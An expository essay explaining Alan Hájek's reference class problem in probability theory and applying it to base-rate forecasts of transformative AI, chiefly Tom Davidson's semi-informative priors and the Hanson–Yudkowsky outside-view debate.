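# Alan Hájek's reference class problem and forecasts of AI risk

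## What the reference class problem is

The reference class problem is a difficulty in working out probabilities. Any event belongs to many classes of similar events, the outcome of interest occurs at different rates in those classes, and no class stands out as the right one. Philosophers have known about this since the nineteenth century, but they mostly treated it as a defect of the theory that probabilities are frequencies. In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that every informative account of probability has the same problem.

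The problem also affects practical forecasting. Forecasters often begin by asking how similar cases turned out, and the answer depends on which cases they count as similar. They can usually make a sensible choice for a new railway line. But most people would not accept any earlier case as similar to the effects of advanced AI, so a forecast of those effects depends far more on the choice.

### John Smith's chances

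Hájek borrows his opening example from the logician John Venn. John Smith is a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis. What is the probability that he will live to 61?

The natural method is to find records of people like him and count the survivors, but this requires choosing the respects in which they must be like him. Venn pointed out that a man has an indefinite number of attributes, and that each puts him in another class. Here are four of John Smith's classes, with invented survival rates.

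| Class | Share who live to 61 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Englishmen aged 50 | 80% |
| Consumptives aged 50, from any country | 30% |
| Consumptive Englishmen aged 50 | 40% |
| Consumptive Englishmen aged 50 who never smoked | 55% |

All four rates could be accurate, and John Smith could belong to all four classes. The rates do not contradict one another, because they describe different groups of people. They also do not converge as the description gets more detailed. The rate is 80% for Englishmen, 40% for Englishmen with the disease, and 55% for Englishmen with both the disease and the smoking history. Another fact about his diet or his job might change it again.

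A *reference class* is the set of cases to which someone assigns an event when working out its probability. A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurs within a reference class, so each percentage in the table is a base rate. It also has the form of a *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given another, written P(A given B). The usual formula divides the probability of both things together by the probability of the second:

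P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than zero.

Suppose the records cover 10,000 Englishmen aged 50, of whom 200 have consumption, and 80 of those 200 reach 61. The probability of reaching 61 given consumption is then 80/10,000 divided by 200/10,000, or 40%.

### The outside view

Forecasters call reasoning from a base rate the *outside view*. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, contrasted this view, which starts from the record of similar cases, with an *inside view*, which builds a prediction from plans and scenarios for the case itself. They argued that decision makers treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the American military, had already described an "internal" and an "external" approach, and blamed the internal one for the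 habit of underestimating how long projects take.

The standard illustration comes from Daniel Kahneman, who in the 1970s led a team writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he recalls asking the members how long they would need to finish a draft. Their guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how other teams had fared from the same point. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and he rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The expert had known all this when he wrote down his own optimistic guess. The team carried on anyway, and the book took eight more years.

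Kahneman calls that result a fluke and rests his case on a general argument that the outside view will give a rough idea of the right answer "if the reference class is properly chosen". In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) turned the outside view into a procedure for transport projects. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, establishes how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. Cost forecasts for rail projects had been off by 45% on average, and the British government took up the method in 2004. Kahneman's condition is easier to meet for railways because many have been finished, but Flyvbjerg concedes that choosing a class becomes harder when a technology is new, and that the method may miss outcomes more extreme than any on record.

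### Two problems under one name

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, called the difficulty "the problem of the reference class" in *The Theory of Probability*, which appeared in English in 1949. He was thinking of single future events. To get a probability for such an event, we must first put it in a class, and different classes give different probabilities.

Hájek states the problem more generally, so that it does not depend on counting anything. We want to know P(X), the unconditional probability of some event or proposition X, but we find only P(X given A), P(X given B) and so on, for the various ways of classifying X. He remarks that the problem is sharper the more these numbers differ. If every class in John Smith's table had a survival rate between 79% and 81%, few people would worry about which one to use.

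Hájek then splits the problem in two. The *metaphysical problem* is what the probability of X is if each class gives a different one. John Smith may have a single true chance of reaching 61, which the tables only approximate, or no single true chance may exist. The *epistemological problem* is which of these probabilities should guide belief and action.

A bet illustrates the epistemological problem. Someone offers John Smith a contract that costs £50 today and pays £100 if he reaches 61. If we ignore interest and assume that only the expected payout matters to him, the contract is worth £80 at the 80% survival rate for Englishmen, so he should buy it, but only £40 at the 40% rate for consumptive Englishmen, so he should refuse. He has to buy or refuse even if philosophers never agree that he has a true chance of survival.

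### Frequentism and the narrowest class

An interpretation of probability is an account of what makes a statement such as "there is a 30% chance of rain" true or false. Frequentists hold that probabilities are relative frequencies. In a 2022 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on how to do good with their careers, Hájek said that frequentists define the probability of an attribute, relative to a reference class, as the share of that class that has the attribute. The reference class problem is plain here because the class is part of the definition. A frequentist cannot state John Smith's probability of survival without first naming a class.

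Hájek rejects both versions of frequentism. *Actual frequentism* counts only what really happens, so if a coin is tossed once, its probability of heads must be either zero or one. A coin tossed an odd number of times cannot be fair on this view, because heads cannot make up exactly half of the results. Likewise, in the class that contains only John Smith, the survival rate will be 0% or 100%.

*Hypothetical frequentism* identifies a probability with the frequency that would emerge in an imagined, very long, perhaps infinite run of trials, rather than with the frequency in the actual record. Hájek doubts that there is any fact about how a real coin would land in an infinite run, because the coin would fall apart long before the end. Hypothetical frequentism also leaves the choice of reference class open, since an endless series of Englishmen aged 50 may have a different limiting frequency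 from an endless series of consumptives aged 50.

Reichenbach, a hypothetical frequentist, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. A wide class ignores things we know about the case, such as John Smith's tuberculosis, but a very narrow class contains too few people to give a reliable survival rate. The standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is 0.4 percentage points for a survival rate of 80% among 10,000 men, but nearly 10 points for a rate of 40% among 25 men. Venn had given similar advice decades earlier, and practical forecasters still follow it. Kahneman and Tversky consider three classes for predicting a book's sales: other books by the same author, books on the same topic, and books of the same general type. They suggest that the second may be best.

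Using the narrowest class with reliable statistics is sensible working advice, but it has several problems as a solution. The rule doesn't say how reliable the statistics must be, and a standard of 1 percentage point would pick out a different class for John Smith than a standard of 10. It also makes the answer depend on which statistics are available. If John Smith's probability of survival were whatever the narrowest reliable table implied, it would change when a clerk finished a better table, even though nothing about his lungs had changed. That may be acceptable in a guide to belief, but it is hard to accept in an account of what his probability is.

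Hájek raises a different objection, that there may be no single narrowest class, and again takes his example from Venn. John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, is thinking of moving to Madeira. In Venn's made-up figures, living there harms nine out of ten Englishmen and benefits nine out of ten consumptives. We have good statistics for both groups but none for consumptive Englishmen. Neither class contains the other, so neither is narrower, and they support opposite predictions about whether the move would help him.

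The two statistics do not determine the rate for people who belong to both groups. Suppose 900 of 1,000 English residents suffer, 900 of 1,000 consumptive residents benefit, and 50 people belong to both groups. All 50 could benefit, if 900 of the other 950 English residents suffer and 850 of the other 950 consumptives benefit. All 50 could also suffer, if 850 of the other English residents suffer and 900 of the other consumptives benefit.

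Most people would use the figures for consumptives, because they think lungs matter more to health than birthplace does. Venn agreed, but he saw that this choice relies on knowledge from outside the tables. That knowledge is hard to turn into a rule. Intuitively, all the evidence relevant to someone's lifespan determines the right reference class, but according to Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, it is unclear what counts as relevant without an appeal to probabilities. Calling the state of the man's lungs relevant already assumes that it changes his probability of survival, so the rule would depend on some of the information about probabilities that it was meant to provide.

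The reference class problem is less serious for an insurance company than for John Smith, because the company insures many people and he has only one life to forecast. Venn observed that an insurer could price consumptive Englishmen from either Madeira table and be right on average in the long run, at least until customers learned which description gave them the lower premium. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues similarly that statistical tools can reduce the problem across a large number of predictions but cannot solve it for one individual.

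### Events without precedent

Some people conclude that one-off events have no probabilities. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Hájek for 80,000 Hours, said he regularly hears this from acquaintances. They accept that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but they think a figure such as 1.5% for a nuclear war in 2027 is silly because nothing like it has happened before. Wiblin answered that no event has happened before if we define it closely enough. Even a coin toss is unique in its details, and if we specify exactly how the thumb moved, the chance of heads becomes either 100% or zero.

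Hájek agreed, and warned of the opposite mistake of describing an event too loosely. The event then becomes merely a case of "something happens", which has many instances but supports no conclusions. He said we want "the right level of grain", a description that is informative and still allows us to assign a probability.

This is a good reply to the claim that novelty rules out probability. But it doesn't explain how to find the right grain, and choosing a grain means choosing a reference class. In Wiblin's example of nuclear war, the base rate of nuclear attack is zero if the class is the years since 1945. It is above zero if the class is wars fought by countries that had nuclear weapons at the time, because that includes the American war against Japan. Neither description is obviously too fine or too loose.

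Kahneman and Tversky were less hopeful about such cases. They called some problems, such as predicting the date of a cure for leukemia, "essentially unique" and said that experts must rely on the details of the case alone. But they also knew that predicting a different quantity can reduce the difficulty. Even if the costs of developing two unrelated products aren't comparable, the percentages by which the projects overran their budgets may be.

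AI forecasters need a device like this because the two events that concern them most have never occurred. *Transformative AI* is AI able to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. An *AI catastrophe* is human extinction, or a lasting loss of human control, caused by AI. Hájek's example in this part of the interview was an Australian football final, and forecasters and their critics have since applied the question of reference classes to AI. Unlike John Smith, who had too many tables to choose from, these two events have no table of past cases until someone decides what broader kind of event they are.

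## Hájek's argument that every informative account of probability faces the problem

If probabilities are frequencies, an event with no past cases has no probability until someone finds a class for it. Many philosophers think probabilities are something else, such as physical tendencies or degrees of belief. Hájek argued in 2007 that these views face another form of the same problem, even though they might allow an unprecedented event to have a probability without anyone choosing a class.

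Hájek's argument is a dilemma. An account of probability can tie an event's probability to something definite, such as the evidence for the event or the apparatus that produces it, but people can describe these in more than one way, and the probability changes with the description. Accounts that leave out this tie, which Hájek calls "no-theory theories", avoid the problem only by leaving it unclear what probability is, or why anyone should let it guide their beliefs and actions. He examines the main accounts one at a time, so an account he did not consider could still avoid the problem.

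### Equal possibilities and logical support

On the *classical* interpretation, which Pierre-Simon Laplace made famous, an event's probability is the share of equally possible cases in which it occurs. A die has six faces and we have no reason to expect one more than another, so the probability of a six is 1/6.

Now suppose all we know about a square is that its sides are between 0 and 1 foot long. What is the probability that they are shorter than half a foot? If we treat equal ranges of length as equally possible, the answer is 1/2. But the area of the square is between 0 and 1 square foot, and the sides are shorter than half a foot exactly when the area is less than a quarter of a square foot. If we treat equal ranges of area as equally possible, the answer is 1/4. We are just as ignorant about the area as about the length, so we have no reason to prefer either answer. Knowledge of how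 a machine had cut the square might give us a reason.

Rudolf Carnap, the best-known defender of the *logical* interpretation, took probability to be the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. A logical probability is therefore always relative to some body of evidence. Hájek points out that it also depends on two other things, which are visible in Carnap's formula for predicting the next observation:

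P(next observation is of type j, given the sample) = (s_j + λ/k) / (s + λ)

Here s is the number of observations so far, s_j is the number of those that were of type j, and k is the number of types that the chosen language distinguishes. The parameter λ, which can be zero or any positive number, sets how cautiously we learn from the sample. It has the same effect as adding λ imaginary observations spread evenly over the k types. If λ is zero, the probability equals the observed frequency, and as λ grows, the probability moves towards 1/k.

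Suppose someone has drawn ten balls from an urn, with replacement, and eight were red. The probability that the next ball is red depends on λ and on whether the language has two types (red and not red) or three (red, white and blue).

| λ | Two types | Three types |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 65% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 34% |

Logic does not determine which λ or which language to use. The choice matters less as observations accumulate. With 800 red balls in 1,000 draws, two types and a λ of 10, the probability is 79.7%, close to the observed 80%. The choice matters most when there have been no observations, because the formula then gives 1/k and the probability depends entirely on how someone has divided the possibilities.

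### Propensities

A *propensity* is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome. Karl Popper, who proposed the idea, attributed propensities to repeatable experimental arrangements. A coin has no propensity to land heads on its own, because the result also depends on how someone tosses it. So a propensity is relative to a description of the set-up. John Smith's propensity to reach 61 may depend on whether the set-up includes only his age and disease or also his house and doctor. Some theorists instead base probabilities on physical symmetries, such as the similarity between a coin's two sides, and these probabilities depend on which symmetries they count.

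Other propensity theorists try to include everything, so that there is no choice of description to make. For David Miller the set-up is the complete situation of the universe at the time, and for James Fetzer it is the complete set of relevant conditions. The philosopher of physics Mario Hubert explains in *Reviving Frequentism* (2020) that Hájek is still dissatisfied because nobody has access to such propensities, so nobody can use them to assign a probability. Hájek therefore counts these accounts among the no-theory theories. This classification is fair if a theory of probability has to offer guidance. But an account like Miller's gives John Smith a single true chance, which answers the metaphysical problem even if it is useless for pricing his life insurance.

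### Degrees of belief

Subjectivists take probabilities to be credences, or degrees of belief. Radical subjectivists such as Bruno de Finetti require only that a person's credences be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. Someone with a credence of 70% in rain and 50% in no rain should be willing to pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 50p for one worth £1 if it doesn't. She would spend £1.20 and get back £1 whatever the weather. Coherence prevents such guaranteed losses but does little else. Arjun Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, observes that someone could coherently be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, as long as she was 1% sure that it won't. He argues that credences with so little connection to evidence can hardly guide medical decisions.

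A radical subjectivist can reply that this demand is too strong. Logic doesn't determine which premises people should believe either, and people don't dismiss it as a no-theory theory of truth. People who start with different credences also often move closer together as they observe more trials of the same kind. This is a reasonable defence of coherence as a minimum standard, but the difficulty remains because someone has to decide which trials are of the same kind, and those who disagree may draw different conclusions from the same data.

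More demanding subjectivists add rules for forming credences. Many of the rules tell a person to defer to an "expert", which need not be a human being:

P(X, given that the expert's probability for X is p) = p

The expert you defer to may be a frequency, an objective chance or a weather forecaster. If it is a frequency, John Smith gets one probability as an Englishman and another as a consumptive. If it is a chance, deferring to it has the same difficulties as propensity accounts. Human experts disagree with one another. Suppose one forecaster says 80% and another says 40%, and you would adopt either forecast if you heard only that one. Averaging them gives 60%, but trusting each forecaster separately doesn't imply that you should average.

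Devanesan brought this argument into medicine in reply to Jonathan Fuller, who had proposed treating an individual patient's risk as a credence. Suppose 3% of a population have a heart attack within ten years, and a patient from that population smokes and has diabetes. Calling her risk a credence doesn't tell her doctor how to combine the figures for the population, smokers and diabetics. The same difficulty arises when a patient takes two drugs that researchers have studied only separately, since the drugs' effects may add up, cancel out or cause harm. Devanesan holds that there is no rational credence to adopt without evidence about the interaction, but he accepts that anyone who has to act needs one. He does not conclude that all credences about individuals are irrational, since we could not safely leave the house without reasonably accurate ones.

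### Conditional probability as the basic notion

The usual ratio formula defines conditional probabilities in terms of unconditional ones. To remedy the problem, Hájek instead treats conditional probabilities as basic.

In one of Hájek's examples, an urn holds 90 red balls and ten white ones, well mixed. The probability that Joe draws a red ball, given that he draws a ball at random from this urn, is plainly 90%. To get that answer from the ratio formula, we would need the probability that Joe draws a ball from the urn at all. We have no idea what that is, and there may be no fact about it. Since we know the conditional probability without knowing either of the quantities in the ratio, the ratio can't be what conditional probability means.

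The formula also fails when the condition has probability zero. If someone picks a point at random on a perfect sphere, the probability that it is in the western half, given that it is on the equator, should be 1/2. But the equator has no area, so the probability of picking a point on it is zero, and the formula requires dividing by zero.

A theory that starts from conditional probabilities can keep the ratio as a special case. Its central rule is:

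P(A and B, given C) = P(A, given B and C) × P(B, given C)

Whenever the last term is above zero, dividing by it gives back the familiar formula, relative to C.

This removes the metaphysical problem by rejecting the question of which probability is the real one. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and there is no need to ask which is her real speed. Likewise, John Smith's probability of reaching 61 is 80% given that he is an Englishman of 50, and 40% given that he also has tuberculosis. On Hájek's view both statements are complete, and Smith has no further probability that is conditional on nothing.

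Benedikt Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, objects that naming the class is not enough, because two mortality tables can give different rates for consumptive Englishmen aged 50. A frequentist could answer that both tables estimate the one true rate for the class. But John Smith has only the tables, so in practice he must choose a table as well as a class.

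Hájek concedes that the epistemological problem remains. John Smith may accept that 80% and 40% are both correct and still not know whether to buy the £50 contract on his survival, because he needs a single probability to calculate the contract's value.

### Using all the evidence

An obvious suggestion is that he use the probability given everything he knows. Carnap made this a principle, on which a person's probability for a hypothesis should equal their prior probability for it conditional on their total evidence.

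Hájek objected to using all the relevant evidence because judging relevance already requires probabilities. Using all the evidence, relevant or not, avoids that circularity, but the total evidence about John Smith probably describes nobody else. As Devanesan notes, no frequency is available for the class of people who share everything known about an individual. Hájek's argument about Carnap also applies, because someone who has fixed the evidence still has to choose a language and a value for λ.

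The philosopher Paul Thorn makes a technical point in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* that supports Hájek here. Suppose your total evidence is that an outcome occurs in 60% of a wide class and 90% of a narrower class inside it, and that the case in question belongs to the narrower one. Carnap's principle requires you to use the prior probability you assigned to the outcome conditional on that evidence, which need not be 90%. The principle doesn't restrict the prior itself, so a radical subjectivist may choose any coherent one, and anyone who wants to limit the choice needs a further rule.

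### Thorn's defence of frequencies

Thorn nevertheless thinks Hájek is too pessimistic about *direct inference*, the practice of inferring the probability of a single case from a frequency. In *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, Thorn writes that Hájek's scepticism relies on "idiosyncratic features of Reichenbach's account", and sets out to repair that account.

One fault of preferring narrower classes is that an artificial class can override a sensible one. Suppose that 70% of dachshunds live to twelve and that Flint is a dachshund. Someone could form a class from Flint and all the dachshunds that die before twelve. This class is narrower than the class of dachshunds, and its survival rate is close to zero. Thorn excludes it by requiring that, as far as the reasoner knows, the individual does not differ in relevant ways from the other members. Flint does differ, because all the other members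 die before twelve by definition.

The same idea explains when a wide class stops being a good guide. Suppose that 51% of all the balls in a company's urns are red, and that a particular ball comes from an urn of 100. With no further information, 51% is a reasonable probability that the ball is red. Then an inspection shows that 49 of the balls in its urn are white, so at most 51 are red, and there may be far fewer. Earlier versions of direct inference would keep the probability at 51%. Thorn rejects that figure because the urn can no longer be treated as an ordinary sample of the company's balls.

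He also proves that preferring specific classes makes predictions more accurate. The proof compares policies that assign the same probability to individuals whom the forecaster can't tell apart. It measures accuracy with *proper scoring rules*, under which people expect to score best by reporting their true credences. If the forecaster knows the frequency in each of the most specific classes she can distinguish, no such policy is more accurate than using those frequencies. For example, if 40% of consumptive Englishmen reach 61, a forecast of 40% for each of them has an average squared error of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for a forecast of 80%.

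This is a real answer to the epistemological problem where the data are good. It does not cover Venn's Madeira case, where nobody has statistics for the overlap between the two classes. In his earlier paper Thorn said that we could follow Reichenbach and suspend judgment about such cases, but that is little help to someone who must decide whether to move. He later offered a formula in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* (2019). If the outcome has frequency r₁ in one class and r₂ in the other, the probability for someone in both is:

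r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂))

The formula comes from pairing members of one class with members of the other and keeping only the pairs in which both members have the outcome or both lack it. These pairs form a more specific class than either original class, and the person in question, paired with himself, belongs to it. In Thorn's example, 60% of people in south-facing apartments own a car and 40% of people on the third floor do, so a man who lives in a south-facing apartment on the third floor has a 50% chance of owning one. A consumptive Englishman in Madeira, with rates of benefit of 10% and 90%, also has a 50% chance of benefiting.

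That seems a fair summary of evenly balanced evidence. But the formula uses only the two rates, so its result is the same whatever the rate in the wider population. Suppose a disease affects 1% of the population, 10% of smokers and 10% of miners. For a smoker who is also a miner, the formula gives 1.2%, far below the rate for either group. The actual rate would be 55% if smoking and mining were independent both among people with the disease and among people without it. Working out how two risk factors combine therefore requires more information than their two rates.

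### Letting physics choose the class

Hubert offers another defence of frequentism, which identifies probabilities with typical long-run frequencies. He calls a pattern of behaviour *typical* if almost all possible initial conditions of the universe would lead to it. A coin has a 50% probability of landing heads because, under almost all initial conditions, a long series of tosses would come up heads about half the time.

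On Hubert's account, the reference class is the actual finite series of events, and the laws of physics determine how the series would continue. He says this solves the metaphysical problem. It also deals with a related difficulty about order. Someone could rearrange an endless series of heads and tails so that two heads came before every tail, which would raise the limiting frequency of heads to two thirds. Hubert replies that the order in which the tosses happen is the physically natural one.

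The account works best for coins and gases. Hubert grants that in practice nobody can calculate most of these frequencies from fundamental physics, so people must rely on past observations or simplifying assumptions. He also assigns no physical probability to single events, and suggests treating their probabilities as subjective degrees of belief. John Smith's chance of reaching 61 would then be a degree of belief, and physics would not determine whether to base it on the series of Englishmen or the series of consumptives.

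### Probabilities as outputs of prediction methods

Höltgen denies that there is a problem to solve. On his view, every probability is the output of a prediction method, in which the forecaster keeps only some facts about the situation and applies a model that turns them into a number. When doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, they presumably described her as a woman with a certain genetic mutation and looked up the rate for such women. The figure was a property of their method, and other doctors could have used a different method.

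Prediction methods are useful when they are *calibrated*. Höltgen calls a set of predictions calibrated if the probabilities add up to the number of events that happen. Suppose that 8,000 of 10,000 Englishmen aged 50 reach 61, but only 80 of the 200 consumptives among them do. Predicting 80% for every man is calibrated for the whole group, since the probabilities add up to 8,000. For the consumptives alone, they add up to 160, which is twice the number of survivors. A company that insures all Englishmen on the same terms can use 80%, but one that insures only consumptives should use 40%. Höltgen concludes that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because people can choose a method they expect to be calibrated on the cases they care about.

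Like Hájek, he rejects a single true probability that belongs to the event itself. He answers the epistemological problem by letting the forecaster's goals decide. This helps the insurer more than it helps John Smith, because a single prediction can be calibrated only if it is close to 0% or 100% and turns out to be right.

Höltgen accepts that his account has difficulty with a few very serious decisions, such as the choice of a treatment for breast cancer, because calibration can't be expected on so small a set. He suggests that people may reasonably be more averse to risk then, and that a method's good record still gives some, perhaps small, reason to trust its next prediction. But two methods with good records can give different predictions for the next case, as the tables for Englishmen and for consumptives do for John Smith.

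## Base rates for the arrival of transformative AI

Forecasters who want a base rate for the arrival of transformative AI must derive one from other inventions. The most explicit attempt is Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization now called Coefficient Giving.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone isolated since 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that most people take as the start of AI research. Each year she learns only how much effort went into AI and that nobody has yet built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Davidson asked what probability she should give, at the start of 2021, to AGI being built by the end of 2036. His central answer was about 8%, and other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18%.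 The estimate leaves out how good AI systems had become by 2021, so he offered it as a starting point and not as his full opinion.

### Trials and the first-trial probability

Davidson began with a rule that Laplace devised for someone who knows almost nothing. If the sun has risen on each of N days, the rule gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2) that it will rise tomorrow, as if the observer had also seen one day with a sunrise and one without. Davidson treated each year of AI research as a *trial*, an attempt with a constant but unknown chance of success. After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance that it will arrive in the next year and a 20% chance that it will arrive within 16 years.

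With one-year trials, Laplace's rule of succession would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% probability of AGI within a year and a 91% probability within ten years. The ten-year figure depends on the length of a trial, rising to 99% if a trial lasts a month and falling to 83% if it lasts two years. The classical interpretation of probability has the same problem with a square of unknown size, where the answer depends on whether the possibilities are divided equally by side length or by area.

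Davidson's remedy is to choose a lower *first-trial probability*, the chance of success in the first year, written here as 1/λ. (Carnap's λ is a different quantity, though his formula also adds imaginary observations.) In the version Davidson used most, the forecaster starts as if she had seen one success in λ imaginary trials. After n real years of failure, her probability of success in the next year is 1/(n + λ).

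Her probability of another failure is therefore (n + λ − 1)/(n + λ) for the next year, (n + λ)/(n + λ + 1) for the year after that, and so on. When we multiply these fractions for m years, almost everything cancels, and the probability of at least one success within m years is:

m / (n + m + λ − 1)

Now count the 65 years from 1957 to 2021 as failures, and ask about the 15 years to the end of 2036.

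| First-trial probability | AGI in the next year | AGI within 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 18.5% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 8.4% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 4.0% |

This simplifies Davidson's model, which combines several ways of counting trials and leaves some probability that AGI is impossible, but it isolates the source of the disagreement. All three rows use the same 65 years of failure and differ only in the first-trial probability, which the forecaster chose before the first of those years. A first-trial probability of 1/100 means even odds of success within 99 years of research, or by 2055. With 1/300, the odds don't become even until 2255.

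### The classes behind the number

Davidson used four reference classes to limit the first-trial probability.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Some |
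| Other high-impact technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary of his own work, Davidson says he mixed reference classes that suggest high probabilities with classes that suggest low ones, so that his estimate would depend less on the choice of any single class. He settled on a probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300. He called all the arguments for these figures fairly weak.

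Some of the figures also depend on choices made within the reference class. For technologies that transformed society, Davidson counted two examples in 10,000 years, the Neolithic and Industrial revolutions, which gives a rate of 1/5,000 a year. He reached 1/130 by assuming that such changes are more likely in years with more technological progress. The assumption is reasonable, but it raises the limit nearly fortyfold. For ambitious technologies, he listed 11 achievements with a median completion time of 75 years. All 11 are successes, because a list of completion times leaves out projects that nobody has finished. He tried to allow for this omission in his cautious estimate.

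Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics helps little here. The best statistics are for mathematical conjectures, and Davidson doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. His reviewers suggested other classes, such as hard business problems, the time from Babbage's designs to Turing's computers, and ancient ambitions like immortality and cheaply turning lead into gold. He didn't work out what these would imply, but anyone who thinks AGI belongs with immortality would presumably start far below 1/1,000. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an explainer from a research group that studies AI trends, concludes that the choice of classes greatly affects the result.

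Hájek and Jeremy Strasser reviewed the report, and Davidson credits them with noticing that reference classes also affect how much a forecaster should learn from failure. If AGI clearly belonged to one class of equally hard problems, she could be confident about its difficulty, and decades of failure should barely change her mind. She should be less confident, and learn more from each failure, if AGI belongs loosely to several very different classes. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, Davidson's probability of AGI by 2036 is 8.9%, but it falls to 6.4% if each failure counts double and rises to 14% if each counts a tenth as much.

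### Three ways of counting trials

Besides counting each calendar year as a trial, Davidson tried counting one each time the total researcher-years ever spent on AI grew by 1%, and each time the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system grew by 1%. His central estimates for 2036 were 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computation.

The estimates rise because AI research was growing quickly. Davidson put its growth at about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so AI was completing more trials each year than a typical field would. But "a typical field" is another reference class. If he had compared AI with the fastest-growing fields, at 8.6% a year, his estimate based on researcher-years would have been 5.1% instead of 8%.

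The forecast also depends on the starting date. With calendar years as trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast for 2036 is 4.2% if the trials began in 1956 and 2.3% if they began around 1650, when philosophers first tried to represent rational thought as a system of symbols. Someone could argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, which would lower the forecast to 0.22%. Davidson answers that ancient years should count for less because technology advanced more slowly then. When he weights each year by technological progress, the forecast with the ancient starting date rises to 3.1%.

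Davidson reached his overall figure of 8% by initially giving 30% weight to each way of counting and 10% to the possibility that AGI will never be built. He then reduced the weight of any rule under which the absence of AGI by 2020 was surprising. The 1% estimate uses a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 and gives no weight to computation and 20% to impossibility. The 18% estimate uses 1/100 and puts most of the weight on a start in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable. Davidson acknowledged that he chose the weights by intuition.

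Research isn't really a series of identical attempts, since later work builds on earlier work. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* answers this objection in an appendix, which reports that a model with several successive steps gives probabilities within a factor of two of the simpler model's after 20 to 50 years of research. On this account, the results depend mainly on the inputs and much less on the form of the model. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it makes the choice of reference classes even more important.

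### Anchoring and evidence

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. Hájek worries that unconstrained Bayesianism looks much the same, because a person may start from any coherent prior, however arbitrary, and then adjust it as evidence comes in.

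Bayesians usually reply that differences between priors matter less as evidence accumulates. In Davidson's model, this takes a long time. After 3,000 years of failure, first-trial probabilities of 1/2 and 1/300 would give almost the same chance of success in the following 15 years, 0.50% and 0.45%. After 65 years of failure, they give 18.5% and 4.0%. People who must decide what to do about AI in this century can't wait for the estimates to converge. Richer evidence than a yearly record of failure might make them converge sooner, but Davidson deliberately left it out.

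Davidson's prior is much less arbitrary than a number picked at random. A first-trial probability of 1/2 would make AGI as likely as not in the first year, and no ambitious technology on his list arrived that fast. A probability below 1/3,000 would give a serious scientific field less than about a 3% chance of reaching a central goal in a century, which is hard to reconcile with what other fields have achieved. These limits let him narrow the calendar-year forecast for 2036 from anything below 20% to between 1.5% and 9%.

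That is progress, but the limits come from the history of other technologies, and someone has to choose which ones. The reference class problem therefore now arises in setting the prior instead of in making the forecast. Davidson's optimistic reading of the class of ambitious technologies gives 1/50, and therefore 12% by 2036. His cautious reading of the same class gives 4.2%, and the conjectures give a figure between the two.

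### The dispute over the outside view

Davidson called his approach an outside view, a term AI forecasters had been arguing about for years. One of its main defenders was the economist Robin Hanson, who also reviewed Davidson's report. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), Hanson put advanced AI in a class with the rise of farming and of industry, each of which had greatly increased the rate of economic growth. Another jump of that size would let the world economy double in weeks instead of years. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he instead reported asking AI researchers how far their own subfields had come towards human-level ability in 20 years. They typically answered 5% to 10%, and at that pace reaching human-level ability would take two to four centuries in total.

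Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had debated Hanson about how suddenly AI might improve, objected in *Outside View as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He accepted the outside view for a student guessing when she will finish her thesis, because many similar students have finished theirs. But he argued that invoking it for something as new as advanced AI tends to end the conversation. One person names a reference class, calls it the outside view and dismisses every argument about how AI works as inside-view bias, and the other person can do the same with a different class.

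This is a fair complaint about people who won't discuss why they chose their class, but it doesn't show that they should ignore past cases. Kahneman's curriculum team knew their project in great detail and still thought they would finish in about two years. Hanson distrusted detailed theories about AI for a similar reason, since nobody had been able to test them on other cases. But he needed some theory about what AI would do to justify comparing it with farming.

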